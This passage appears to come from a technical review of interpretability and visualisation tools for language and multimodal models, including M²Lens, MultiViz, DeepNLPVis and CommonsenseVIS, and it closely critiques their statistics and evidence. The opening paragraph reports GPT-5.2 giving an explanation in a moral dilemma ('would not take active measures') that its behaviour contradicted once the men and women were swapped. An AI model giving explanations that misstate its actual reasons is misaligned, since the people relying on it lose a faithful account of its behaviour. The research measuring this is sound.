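However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

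In the most relevant study, Brandl and Eberle asked four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, to list the words that supported their classifications. On English film reviews, the lists agreed moderately with human annotations (kappa mostly between 0.4 and 0.6). Tests that altered the input showed that the listed words were relevant to the prediction. Gradient-based attributions tended to emphasise formatting and structural tokens, which people never mark, so they would get a low overlap score even if the model also used the words people marked.

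A model's own list could therefore be a practical substitute on short texts, especially for someone with only black-box access. But for the film reviews and news articles, Brandl and Eberle requested a list only after a correct answer, so their results there don't cover the mistakes developers most want to understand. A model may also list the words a person would expect. A developer can test the list by deleting those words and running the model again, as she would with an attribution.

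## Linking views of the dataset, its subsets and single inputs

Suppose the film classifier calls a favourable review negative, and an attribution assigns most of the weight for that prediction to the word "dvd". The attribution covers only that review, so to find out whether the word causes errors elsewhere, the developer needs the other reviews that mention DVDs, their labels and the model's predictions for them. If she starts instead from the accuracy figure and a chart of all the scores, she can see how many mistakes there are but not what caused them.

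Multi-level tools link these displays, so a selection in one filters the rest. The developer can go from a cluster of mistakes to the words they share, then to one sentence, then back to every other sentence with the same word. The links help her count cases and choose which ones to test, but they don't make an attribution more faithful. If the method wrongly attributes a prediction to "dvd" in one review, it may do the same in fifty others, and the error will look like a pattern.

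### What counts as a level

Three systems apply this idea to different kinds of model. *M²Lens* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) covers models that judge a speaker's sentiment from video. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) covers models that combine several types of input, such as a photograph and a question about it. *DeepNLPVis* (Li and colleagues) covers text classifiers such as the developer's.

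| System | Levels | What changes between them |
|---|---|---|
| M²Lens | Global, subset, local | The number of inputs on display |
| DeepNLPVis | Corpus, sample, word | The thing under study: a dataset, a sentence or a word |
| MultiViz | Four stages, from input to prediction | The part of the model's computation |

The word level in DeepNLPVis collects one word's uses from many sentences, so moving from a sentence to a word returns the user to a view across the dataset. MultiViz's stages mostly concern a single input, but one of them also retrieves similar inputs from the rest of the data.

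### M²Lens: words, voice and face

M²Lens computes SHAP values for the features of each video clip and adds them up separately for the speaker's words, voice and face. Each clip then has three totals, positive or negative. The program sorts the clips by applying these rules in order:

1. If any of the three totals is smaller than a minimum size, the clip goes into "others".
2. If one total has the same sign as the overall sum and makes up a large enough share of the combined size, the clip is a case of dominance.
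3. If two totals have opposite signs and the overall sum is small relative to the combined size, it is a conflict.
4. If two totals have the same sign, they complement each other.

The program chooses the cut-offs that best separate the groups. The following invented clips show how the rules work with a minimum of 0.05, a dominance cut-off of 60% and a conflict cut-off of 30%, taking the combined size as the sum of the three totals without their signs:

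| Words | Voice | Face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Dominance: words make up 75% |
| −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Conflict: the sum is 8% of the combined size |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Complement |
| +1.0 | 0 | 0 | Others |

The last two results are odd. Among three non-zero numbers, at least two always share a sign, so "complement" covers every clip left over from the earlier rules, including the third one, whose face total has the opposite sign to the other two. The fourth clip fails the first rule even though it depends on words alone, which is the clearest case of dominance. A user should therefore check the three totals before relying on a group's name.

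An NLP researcher used M²Lens to examine a transformer on a benchmark of film-review videos. The global view showed that words often dominated the predictions, and it revealed a dense group of clips in which the words pushed the predictions strongly towards "negative" and the errors were fairly large. When he selected this group, the subset view listed its frequent features, including "not", which appeared in 21 clips. The local view then showed individual failures, including some involving phrases like "not bad", which the model treated as two negative signals.

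The route from overview to example is clear, but the 21 clips are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researcher selected them for strongly negative words and large errors. A fairer count would cover every clip that contains "not", including those the model got right. He could also replace "not bad" with "good" in the transcript, keep the voice and face unchanged, and see how much the prediction changes.

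### MultiViz: four stages of a prediction

MultiViz divides a prediction into four stages, which need different grades of access:

| Stage | What the user learns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance within each type of input | Which words matter, and which parts of the image | Inputs and outputs with LIME or SHAP; gradients with gradient methods |
| Interactions between types | Which part of the image the model combines with a given word | Inputs and outputs with older methods; gradients with the new one |
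| Representations | What activates each feature in the last hidden layer | Layer states, plus one of the methods above |
| Prediction | How much each feature adds to the answer | Layer states |

The new method for the second stage starts from the idea that a model's output has a part *A* that depends on the text *t*, a part *B* that depends on the image *v* and a part *C* that depends on both:

$$f(t,v)=A(t)+B(v)+C(t,v)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial t\,\partial v}=\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial t\,\partial v}$$

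Differentiating once by the text and once by the image removes the parts that depend on only one of them and leaves their interaction. For a question about birds, the program takes the gradient for the word "birds", then measures how that gradient responds to each pixel. The result should highlight the birds in the photograph. This takes seconds, while an older method that only queries the model can need up to 10,000 runs.

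Liang and colleagues checked the method on computer-generated pictures of simple objects, using a model with 99.5% accuracy that presumably relies on the right object. Across 52 phrase-object pairs, the correct object ranked first 55.8% of the time and in the top two 80.7%. The results were much weaker on photographs, where the method matched phrases to the right regions 44% of the time for one model and 35% for another, compared with 34% for random matching.

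They also say MultiViz passes the randomisation tests described in the previous section, but their evidence is that its displays differ between inputs and between two trained models. Replacing one model's parameters with random numbers would be a stricter test.

In the third stage, the user sees which parts of the current input activate a feature, and then the other inputs that activate it most strongly. The fourth stage fits a linear model that predicts the answer from as few of these features as possible.

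### MultiViz's experiments with users

To find out whether the stages help people understand a model, Liang and colleagues asked participants to predict its answers. For each of three datasets, they divided 15 people with some knowledge of machine learning into five groups of three. Each group saw one more stage, or part of a stage, than the group before, and everyone judged 20 inputs. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the model's answer:

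| What the group saw | Questions about photographs | Film genres | Sentiment in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance only | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Also interactions | 65.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Also what activates the main features in this input | 61.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| Also other inputs that activate those features | 71.7% | 61.7% | 100% |
| Also the weight of each feature | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100% |

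On the photographs, agreement between participants also rose, from 0.39 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Similar inputs from elsewhere in the data seem to have been especially useful, as adding them raised the score by 5 to 22 percentage points. Another group skipped the first two stages and saw only these inputs and the feature weights. It reached 71.7% on the photographs.

With only three people per group, one unusually good participant could produce several of these differences. The study also had no group without explanations. A person who simply answers the question about a photograph will match the model whenever both are right, so some of the 55% may not be due to MultiViz. The number of options also affects how often participants match the model, and they chose between two sentiments, ten genres or at most four answers about a photograph.

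Another experiment did include such a group. Ten people sorted a model's mistakes on photographs into failures to perceive the input, failures to connect words with the image and failures to reason from both. Agreement was 0.60 with MultiViz and 0.14 without it, and average confidence was 4.21 out of 5 with it and 2.15 without. Nobody knew the true categories, so we can't tell from these figures whether people sorted the mistakes correctly, since the same misleading display could have led all five members of a group to the same wrong answer.

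The most convincing result came when Liang and colleagues traced an error in LXMERT, a model that answers questions about photographs, to its source. They looked for features that were active when the model made mistakes, and two of the top five concerned colour. The model was right on only 5.5% of questions for which either the correct answer or its own answer was "blue". Liang and colleagues then read the code and found that a popular version of the software swapped the red and blue channels of every image before the model received it. As in the What-If Tool's two bug cases, they used the display to decide where to look and the code to confirm the cause.

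### What developers wanted from DeepNLPVis

DeepNLPVis grew out of the survey of 38 students and professional developers described in the first section. Li and colleagues received 46 questionnaires and discarded eight incomplete ones. The respondents had tried an average of five models in their latest project, and 84.2% were interested or extremely interested in a tool that could examine different models in the same way.

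More than 80% of respondents rated an overview of the model's performance and behaviour on the training data as important or very important. More than 70% said the same about finding key samples, finding key words and understanding how each affects the prediction. The figure for changes from layer to layer was 63.2%. These answers are a reasonable basis for a design with several levels, though the respondents had not yet tried the tool.

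### Measuring a word by adding noise

To compare layers and models, DeepNLPVis needs a measure that means the same thing in all of them. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, point out that gradients don't always meet this requirement. In one network, a gradient method highlighted the third layer only because that layer's parameters were larger.

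They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$\mathrm{MI}(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is what remains once *Y* is known. Calculating this directly for a large network is impractical, so Guan and colleagues estimate it with noise. They add random noise to every word's embedding and make it as strong as possible without changing the layer's output much. If *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of the noise for word *i*, the program minimises

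$$L(\sigma)=-\sum_i\log\sigma_i+\frac{1}{K\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\lVert\Phi(x+\varepsilon)-h\rVert^2}{\sigma_h^2}\right]$$

Here *x* is the sentence's embeddings, *ε* the noise, Φ the network up to the chosen layer and *h* that layer's original output. *K* is the length of an embedding, *σ<sub>h</sub>*² is the variance of the layer's output, and *λ* sets the balance between the terms. The first term rewards stronger noise, and the second penalises changes to the output. In "It is very funny!", the layer's output tolerates a lot of noise in "It", because the layer has kept little information about that word, but only a little in "funny". The calculation treats words as independent, as SHAP's usual approximation does.

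Li and colleagues apply the noise at a later point. They add it to a word's state at layer *ℓ*, run the remaining layers and measure the average change in the prediction score *s*:

$$\Delta s_i=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon_i}\!\left[\frac{\phi\big(h^{(\ell)}(w_i)+\varepsilon_i\big)-s}{\sigma_s}\right]$$

The function *φ* stands for the remaining layers and *σ<sub>s</sub>* for the standard deviation of the score. A larger change in either direction means the word contributes more. Repeating the calculation at each layer shows where a word gains or loses influence.

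### Which class a word favours

The sign of Δ*s<sub>i</sub>* is meant to show which class a word supports. The word supports "positive" if disturbing it lowers the score for "positive", and "negative" if disturbing it raises that score. A word that changes the score by less than a margin, 0.02 by default, counts as irrelevant to both classes. When there are more than two classes, the user picks two and the program rescales their scores to add up to 1.

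Li and colleagues' experts chose the margin by checking that the results looked sensible, for instance that "ipo" was classed as a business word and "time" as irrelevant. The best margins ranged from about 0.01 for short reviews to 0.05 for long texts. This is a practical way to tidy a display, but sensible-looking colours are then weak evidence that the measure is faithful, because they partly result from the chosen margin.

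A more serious weakness of the formula is that noise pushes a word's state in all directions, so its effects can cancel out. For example, a simple classifier might add up a number for each word and convert the total into a score, with a total of 2 giving 0.88. If noise in one word makes the total 1 or 3 with equal probability, the scores are 0.73 and 0.95, which average 0.84. The average score falls by 0.04 whether the word was "superb" or "dull", so the formula would count both words as supporting "positive".

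Real networks are more complicated than the example, and DeepNLPVis shows words of both colours within one sentence. But the example gives a developer good reason to check a word's sign when it matters, by deleting the word and rerunning the model.

### Finding phrases inside the model

As a sentence passes through the layers, each word's state absorbs information from other words. DeepNLPVis estimates how much of each original word is present in each state and lists these estimates in a context vector. In the phrase "a good movie", each word's state at the first layer contains only that word, so the vectors for "good" and "movie" might be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. At a later layer they might be (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), only 0.14 apart.

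The program groups neighbouring words with similar vectors and treats each group as a phrase. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, "the original" formed a group at layer 4 and "a good movie" at layer 7. The program also measures how much information passes between words that aren't neighbours. In the same sentence, "good" turned negative at layer 6 after absorbing information from "n't", a change the developer would hope to see in "The film isn't good". But similar vectors show only that information from the words has mixed. Testing a rewrite such as "isn't bad" can help the developer check whether the model used that information correctly.

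### Three linked views

The corpus level begins with a confusion matrix. After the user picks two classes, a second chart places each training sample by its prediction score on the vertical axis and by similarity to other samples on the horizontal axis. Keywords appear beside the samples, in sizes that depend on

$$\mathrm{Importance}(w)=\log\big(\mathrm{tf}(w)+1\big)\times\mathrm{Contribution}(w)$$

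where tf is the number of times the word occurs. The logarithm keeps common words from taking over the display. A word that occurs 53 times still gets about 60% of the weight of one that occurs 788 times.

The sample level shows a list of sentences and a diagram of how information flows through the selected one. Each word is drawn as a line from the first layer to the last. The line's width shows the word's contribution, and its colour shows which class the word supports. Curves connect distant words that exchange a lot of information.

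At the word level, one display ranks words by their contribution at each layer. For the BERT film classifier, "movie" and "film" lost influence slowly until layer 10 and then quickly, while "laughs" gained influence in the last few layers. A second display groups a word's uses by context. By layer 11, BERT had a positive group for "like" that included "if you like" and "might like", separate from negative uses such as "feels like". One expert who advised on the design had wanted to know whether a model could tell these meanings of "like" apart.

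### From a set of mistakes to "dvd"

An expert with three years' experience used DeepNLPVis to diagnose the BERT classifier. He selected all the misclassified training samples in the corpus view and looked at their most important words. "Superficial" was strongly negative until the last layer, where it became positive. He found a possible explanation in the list of samples, where "a superficial way" was labeled positive and "the superficial way" negative.

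He then noticed "dvd", which was strongly negative although the word expresses no opinion. Of the samples that contained it, 39 were negative and 14 positive. He opened a positive sample that BERT had classified as negative. In the flow diagram, "dvd" was negative from the first layer, and at layer 10 this negative signal reached the summary token, an extra token that BERT uses for its final prediction. He concluded that the model had learned a spurious correlation.

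"Care" had a similar imbalance, with 191 negative samples and 100 positive ones, but he accepted it because phrases like "who cares" really are negative. He needed his own knowledge of language, not just the counts, to treat 66% negative as reasonable for "care" and 74% as a fault for another word.

The 53 samples may also come from fewer than 53 reviews, since the training set includes fragments as short as "a superficial way" and several samples could be pieces of the same sentence. The flow diagram also depends on the sign, which could be wrong for the simple classifier above, where every word in a sentence with a negative prediction would seem to favour "negative". Deleting "dvd" from the misclassified review would be a direct test. If the prediction became positive, the word was responsible, at least in that sentence.

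The expert removed "dvd" from all 53 samples, did the same with "subconscious", and corrected the labels of one sample containing "superficial" and one containing "attal". After further training, BERT correctly classified eight samples it had previously misclassified. This result is encouraging but limited, because the eight appear to be training samples, and a model can learn its training samples without improving on new ones.

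Li and colleagues report no test accuracy for these repairs alone, and it would hardly have reflected their effect. If "dvd" is as rare in the test data as in the 67,349 training samples, only one or two of the 1,821 test sentences contain it. A few dozen new reviews that mention DVDs, half of them favourable, would test the repairs far better.

### The same answer by different routes

Another expert compared BERT with ELMo+LSTM, an older, less accurate type of network. Both correctly classified a sentence as negative that begins "if this sappy script was the best the contest received". In BERT's diagram, information from "if" reached the rest of the sentence in the middle layers, and "was the best" changed from positive to negative. The older network seemed to rely on a few strong words, such as "reject" and "bad".

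The diagrams suggest that the networks differ in whether they relate the words in a long sentence or just count them, the question raised in the first section. A single sentence can't establish a general difference, but the expert could now write several with the same structure and no strongly negative words. If his reading is right, BERT should do better on them.

The expert also found that "deceptively" was the older network's most important positive keyword. It occurred in 35 positive samples and one negative sample, so this looked like another spurious correlation.

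### Six or seven more correct sentences

Both experts then tried to improve their models. The first had noticed that "love", "little" and "bad" contributed less than he expected in BERT's last two layers. He inserted an adapter, a small trainable module, into the last four layers and kept the original parameters fixed. The second trained the older network to match BERT's predictions, a technique called distillation.

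| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain out of 1,821 | Gain out of 872 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter in BERT | 93.23% | 93.92% | About 13 | 6 |
| Distillation into ELMo+LSTM | 88.53% | 89.33% | About 15 | 7 |

Li and colleagues call these test accuracies, but they were probably measured on the 872 validation sentences. All four percentages correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 872, and none does for the 1,821 test sentences. The gains would then be from 813 to 819 correct answers and from 772 to 779.

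For two models tested on the same sentences, the usual check is McNemar's test, which ignores the sentences on which both are right or both are wrong. If *b* is the number that only the new model gets right and *c* the number that only the old one does, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The accuracies for BERT reveal only that *b* − *c* is probably 6. An exact version of the test, which suits small counts, gives these probabilities of a difference at least this large between two equally good models:

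| Only the new model right | Only the old model right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.33 |

The gain is not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level unless the adapter fixed six sentences and broke none. Even 1,821 sentences would be too few to detect such gains reliably. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that for a model with 97.2% accuracy on that test set, an improvement would need to be at least 1.02 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. Both gains in DeepNLPVis are smaller than that. On another dataset, with 1,725 examples and 92.0% accuracy, the figure was 1.62 points.

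### What a control would have to show

Even a solid gain wouldn't show that DeepNLPVis caused it. Adapters and distillation were established techniques, and a developer who knew only that BERT scored 93% and the older network 89% might well have tried distillation. An adapter also adds parameters and training, which could help regardless of what the expert saw in DeepNLPVis.

A control for the adapter could place an identical module in the first four layers. If the expert's diagnosis was right, the module should help more in the last four. A control for the data repairs could remove equally common words chosen at random. Each version needs several training runs because results vary with the random seed, which determines the starting values of newly added parameters and the order of the training data. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes hundreds of runs of BERT on each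 of four datasets, in which changing only the seed could change the results substantially. Each change would have to beat its control by more than this variation, on sentences not used to choose either.

MultiViz provides an example of such a control. Before they found the swapped colour channels, Liang and colleagues tried to repair LXMERT by training it on 500 extra questions. They chose the questions in several ways and repeated each version ten times:

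| How they chose the extra questions | Gain on "blue" questions | Gain overall |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Those on which the model was least certain | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| With two features unrelated to colour | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| With the two colour features | 30.5 | 1.2 |

The comparison with unrelated features is the most useful one because it uses the same procedure and changes only what the users had discovered. Most of the gain also appears where it should, in the 1,729 "blue" questions. Their 30.5-point improvement amounts to about 530 more correct answers, nearly three quarters of the overall gain on roughly 60,000 questions.

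This is good evidence that the discovery about colour was worth acting on. But developers may not have needed MultiViz to make it, since a table of accuracy for each answer would also have shown the failure on "blue". Finding out would require comparing developers who use the tool with others who spend the same time with a list of errors and simple charts.

### Long texts and many layers

In Li and colleagues' study, BERT has 12 layers and the film-review samples average 13 tokens. The flow diagram becomes hard to use with much longer inputs because it draws one line per word, plus the strongest 5% of the links between distant words. Those links add about seven curves between one layer and the next for 13 tokens, and would add about 50,000 for 1,000 tokens.

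Li and colleagues suggest grouping similar layers and showing only representative words. This would make the diagram readable, but someone has to choose those words before seeing what the others do. In the "dvd" case, the important word expressed no opinion, so a summary could easily leave it out.

Computation is another limit. DeepNLPVis has to process the whole training set in advance, and the number of word pairs grows with the square of the text's length. M²Lens needed about 25 minutes to compute SHAP values for 2,000 clips. Experts also took an average of 25.5 minutes to get used to DeepNLPVis and about 20 minutes to learn M²Lens.

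A large number of possible answers also causes problems. With over 3,000 answers to questions about photographs, MultiViz's linear model gives no weight to rare ones such as "abstract", so the tool has no meaningful features to display for them. DeepNLPVis compares two classes at a time, which is manageable for four news categories because they form only six pairs. Li and colleagues note that in summarisation or translation every possible next word would be a class, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs.

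## Checking commonsense reasoning against a knowledge graph

Annotators can mark the evidence in a film review, but the fact that decides a commonsense question is usually missing from the text. "Take an umbrella when it rains" makes sense only to someone who knows that umbrellas keep people dry. An annotator could mark "umbrella" and "rains", but no word in the sentence states the connection between them. An attribution that gave both words high scores would match the annotation perfectly, even if the model had only learned that the two words often occur together.

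CommonsenseVIS, by Wang and colleagues, takes the missing facts from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores everyday knowledge as links between words or phrases. For example, a UsedFor link could connect "umbrella" to "protection from rain". The graph has over 8 million words and phrases, over 21 million links and 36 general types of relation, including AtLocation and Causes.

The researchers demonstrated the tool on CommonsenseQA, a dataset of 12,102 multiple-choice questions with five answers each. Crowd workers wrote the questions around links in ConceptNet, which also supplied most of the wrong answers, so the links alone can't identify the right answer. For example, houses and movie theatres both have air conditioning, so the model has to use the rest of the question to choose between them.

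### Matching a question to the graph

CommonsenseVIS processes each question in four steps:

1. It looks up every run of one, two or three words in ConceptNet and keeps the longest match, so "air conditioning" counts as one concept. It ignores words like "the" and treats different forms of a word as the same.
2. It searches for paths of up to two links that connect these concepts with the question's main concept and the correct answer.
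3. It computes SHAP values for the words in the question. Words that strongly support the model's answer become the "model concepts".
4. It compares the model concepts with the concepts from ConceptNet and lists those that appear in only one of the two sets.

One question is about how a person who avoids leafy greens can obtain minerals. The correct answer is "multivitamin", but the model chose "ore". Its answer depended on the words "minerals" and "obtained", but not on "person" or "leafy greens". This suggests that the model treated the question as one about mining.

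The ConceptNet set is a looser standard than human annotations because nobody has judged which of its words matter. In one group of questions, the concepts the model most often missed included "man" and "want", which the user reasonably dismissed as unimportant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search can return irrelevant concepts and that it misses long phrases and facts more than two links away.

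High overlap does not guarantee a right answer either. In another group, the model gave weight to most of the ConceptNet concepts and still answered badly.

### A linear map from questions to answers

Comparing concepts reveals little about the links between them, so CommonsenseVIS has a separate test of whether the model has learned a relation. Let each row of *X* be the embedding of a question and the same row of *Y* the embedding of its correct answer. The program looks for the matrix *W* that best turns one into the other:

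$$W=\underset{W}{\arg\min}\;\lVert XW-Y\rVert_2$$

It fits *W* using only the questions the model answered correctly, then applies it to all the questions. If the transformed questions for a relation are close to their answers, the user can take this as a sign that the model has learned the relation.

The value of this test depends on how many questions the researchers used to fit *W*, which they don't report. They don't give the width of the embeddings either, but it follows from their choice of model, the large version of UnifiedQA-v2. That model is built on Google's language model T5 (Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi, *UnifiedQA-v2*, 2022). The large T5 represents each token by 1,024 numbers, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The user study used the 1,221 validation questions, of which the model got about 867 right. If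 the researchers fitted *W* only to the questions the model got right, they had fewer questions than dimensions.

A small example shows why this would be a problem. Suppose each question's embedding has two numbers and each answer is a single number:

| Question | Answer | Answer after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 7 |
| (3, 1) | 7 | 5 |
| Weights that fit exactly | 1.8 and 1.6 | 0.6 and 3.2 |

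The weights in the second column give 1 × 1.8 + 2 × 1.6 = 5 and 3 × 1.8 + 1 × 1.6 = 7. If we swap the answers, other weights fit just as well, so a perfect fit isn't evidence of which answer belongs to which question. With 867 questions of 1,024 numbers each, the weights would almost certainly map every correctly answered question exactly to its answer, even if the answers had been shuffled.

The fit excluded the 354 questions that the model got wrong, so nothing would pull them towards their answers. A user would therefore see well-aligned green dots and stray red ones even if the embeddings contained no information about the relation. The user could easily misread this pattern as evidence that the model hadn't learned the relation in the red cases.

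The objection would be weaker if the researchers had fitted *W* to several thousand of the dataset's other 10,881 questions. Two checks would settle whether the objection holds. One is to fit the map to some of the correctly answered questions and test it on the rest. The other is to shuffle the answers, refit the map and see whether the alignment gets worse.

The clusters may also look neater than they are. The program uses UMAP to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions, and in this mode it gives UMAP each question's relation as a label. UMAP then places questions with the same label closer together, so a tidy cluster for AtLocation partly reflects the labels.

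### Facts that a model knows but a linear map misses

Wang and colleagues caution that a model may capture a relation non-linearly, in which case the map would fail even though the model could answer correctly. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found good evidence that this happens. They studied 47 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, and used only facts that the model got right.

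Their method avoids the problem of too few questions. They measured how small changes in the model's internal state *s* for a subject, such as "Miles Davis", affect the state *F*(*s*) from which the model predicts its answer. Averaging over eight examples gave a map for each relation:

$$F(s)\approx\beta Ws+b,\qquad W=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right]$$

Here *b* is a constant term, and *β* corrects for the map's tendency to underestimate the size of changes. The researchers then tested the map on new subjects. For 48% of the relations, it matched the model's answer for most subjects. For others, such as the chief executive of a company, it often failed even though the model answered correctly. They also ran the map in reverse to work out how to change a subject's state so that the model would name a different instrument. These tests provide much stronger evidence than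 two clusters that look alike.

The success of such maps also depends on more than how well a model knows a relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted them for the open model OLMo-3-7B. The map matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers. They could partly predict these differences without using the relation. They put the neutral words "is known for" after each subject and checked how highly the model's answer to the real question ranked among its predictions for what came next. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the maps' success.

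The number of possible answers matters too. The map for the gender of a name did better than the ranking predicted, probably because it had only two possible answers. A badly aligned cluster in CommonsenseVIS could therefore mean that the model doesn't know the relation, that the relation has many possible answers, or that the answers aren't what the model most readily associates with the subject.

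### From the global view to "movie theatre"

The global view has two scatterplots, one of questions and one of correct answers. Bars between them show how common each relation is and how often the model answers correctly when it appears. When the user draws a loop around some dots, the subset view groups those questions by topic. Each group has a bar for accuracy, a bar for the overlap between model concepts and ConceptNet concepts, and a list of the concepts that differ. The instance view shows individual questions with their SHAP values, and lets the user edit a question and rerun the model.

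One participant in the user study started with AtLocation, the most common relation. Its clusters seemed to match well, but he noticed a dense patch of red dots and selected it. In the subset view, one group had noticeably low accuracy, and its most frequent model concepts were words like "a", "the" and "you". He suspected that the model was relying on superficial features, so he opened the model's wrong answers.

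In one question, a man wants air conditioning while he watches the game on Saturday. The correct location is "house", but the model chose "movie theatre". "Watch the game" had no highlight, which means it contributed little to the answer. The participant rewrote the words around "watches" several times, adding things that people rarely watch in a cinema, such as television. The model still chose "movie theatre". He found similar mistakes in other questions and concluded that the model links "watch" with "movie" and doesn't understand the context.

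The repeated edits are good evidence that the model ignored what the man was watching, but weaker evidence that "watch" caused the mistake. If the phrase mattered as little as the highlighting suggests, the model may have chosen "movie theatre" because of "air conditioning" alone. Deleting the whole clause about the game would help to distinguish the two explanations, because if the answer stayed the same, "watch" couldn't have caused it.

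Another participant used the same method to find a strength. He selected a large cluster of correctly answered AtLocation questions, saw that many were about offices and rooms, and searched for those words. Accuracy was 90.00% for "office" and 88.89% for "room", compared with 71% overall. But he had chosen the words because they were common among correct answers, which makes high accuracy likely on the same data. The samples may also be small: 88.89% could be 8 correct answers out of 9, which would give a Wilson interval of 57% to 98%.

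### Editing the model

Users can bookmark wrong answers and have the program change the model's parameters to correct them. It uses MEND, an existing method in which small "editor" networks learn to turn one desired answer into a limited change to the model, here in the last two blocks of its encoder and decoder. Training the editors balances two aims:

$$L=-w_e\log p_{\theta'}(y'_e\mid x'_e)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{loc})\,\big\Vert\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x_{loc})\big)$$

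*θ* stands for the original parameters and *θ′* for the edited ones. The first term is small when the edited model gives the desired answer *y′<sub>e</sub>* to a reworded version *x′<sub>e</sub>* of the question. The second is small when the model's predictions for unrelated questions *x<sub>loc</sub>* stay the same. *w<sub>e</sub>* sets the balance between the two terms. The paper's version has an extra minus sign in the first term, which would reward wrong answers and is presumably a misprint. The researchers made the reworded questions by translating the originals into German and back, and by replacing, inserting or deleting words.

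Two participants edited the model, and both times it then gave the desired answer to every bookmarked question:

| Bookmarked questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers out of 1,221 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of emotions | 71.01% | 70.93% | 867 to 866 |
| Movies | 71.01% | 70.84% | 867 to 865 |

These small drops are net figures, because the bookmarked questions were among the same 1,221 and the model had answered them wrong before the edit. If the participant corrected five questions about emotions and the total number of correct answers still fell by one, the edit must have made six other answers wrong. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of bookmarked questions, so we don't know how many correct answers were lost.

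The results don't show whether the model learned anything general, either. To find out, the researchers would need to test it on emotion or movie questions that nobody had used for editing.

Some corrections may not improve the model. One question about emotions asks what releasing built-up energy leads to. The dataset's answer is "wonderful", but the model chose "exhaustion", which many people would accept. Participants noticed similar problems elsewhere in the dataset, such as a question about where seaweed comes from, which the model answered with "sea" when only "ocean" counted as correct. Editing the model to match such labels teaches it to reproduce the dataset's answers without improving its common sense.

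### What the evaluation measured

To check whether ConceptNet was a suitable reference, an outside expert read 100 randomly chosen validation questions with the paths the program had found. In 91 cases, the paths contained the knowledge needed to answer (Wilson interval 84% to 95%). Coverage was this high partly because the dataset's questions came from ConceptNet. Even so, the program found no path from "potato" to Maryland for a question about official vegetables. For a question about the newest baseball stadium, it found cities with stadiums but nothing about which stadium was newest.

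The check measured whether the necessary facts were present, but not how many irrelevant facts accompanied them. One study participant said the retrieved relations weren't always the ones a person would use to reach the answer.

Ten postgraduate students and alumni with experience of language models took part in the user study. After a tutorial and some practice, they had about 20 minutes for five tasks, then rated the tool from 1 to 5:

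| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The tool helps me identify the relevant commonsense knowledge | 4.7 |
| It relates the model's performance to concepts and relations | 4.6 |
| It helps me infer how the model reasons about concepts | 4.4 |
| I am confident in my findings | 4.4 |
| The global view helps me infer how the model learns relations | 4.4 |
| The instance view helps me see whether the model uses proper information | 4.8 |
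| The subset view is easy to understand | 3.2 |

These ratings show that experienced people liked the tool, but they don't establish that the users' findings were right. The rating for inferring how the model learns relations is a particular concern because the view used for this includes the linear map, whose clusters could look convincing even if they meant nothing.

The participants also had no other tool to compare it with. They described the instance view as close to the way people already analyse models, and gave it the highest rating for usefulness. A further study could give half of the participants only the instance view and the other half all three views, then check whether the second group finds more problems that further testing confirms.

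Participants spent 63% of their interaction time in the global view, 28% in the instance view and 9% in the subset view. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign that people valued the overview. But three of the five tasks required participants to look at overall performance, relations or clusters in the scatterplots, which are all in the global view. Some participants also found it hard to match clusters between the two plots, and this difficulty adds time without making the view more useful. The averages in the log data fit eight people better than ten, so two participants' logs may be missing.

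### When the reference is wrong

A mismatch between a model and a knowledge graph can come from a flaw in the graph. Boggust and colleagues encountered this when they used Abstraction Alignment to compare a hospital dataset with ICD-9, an international hierarchy of 21,116 codes for diseases and procedures. The comparison covered codes that people, rather than a model, had assigned to 3,372 sets of clinical notes. Developers use these coded notes to build and test automatic coding systems.

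Four professionals who work with these codes explored the results and were worried by how often "unspecified" codes appeared, because good coders ask the doctor for details and choose a precise code. A model trained on such data could learn to overuse unspecified codes too. But the hierarchy was also part of the problem, and the World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the next edition. A developer who sees many unspecified codes can't tell from that alone whether to correct the labels or replace the hierarchy.

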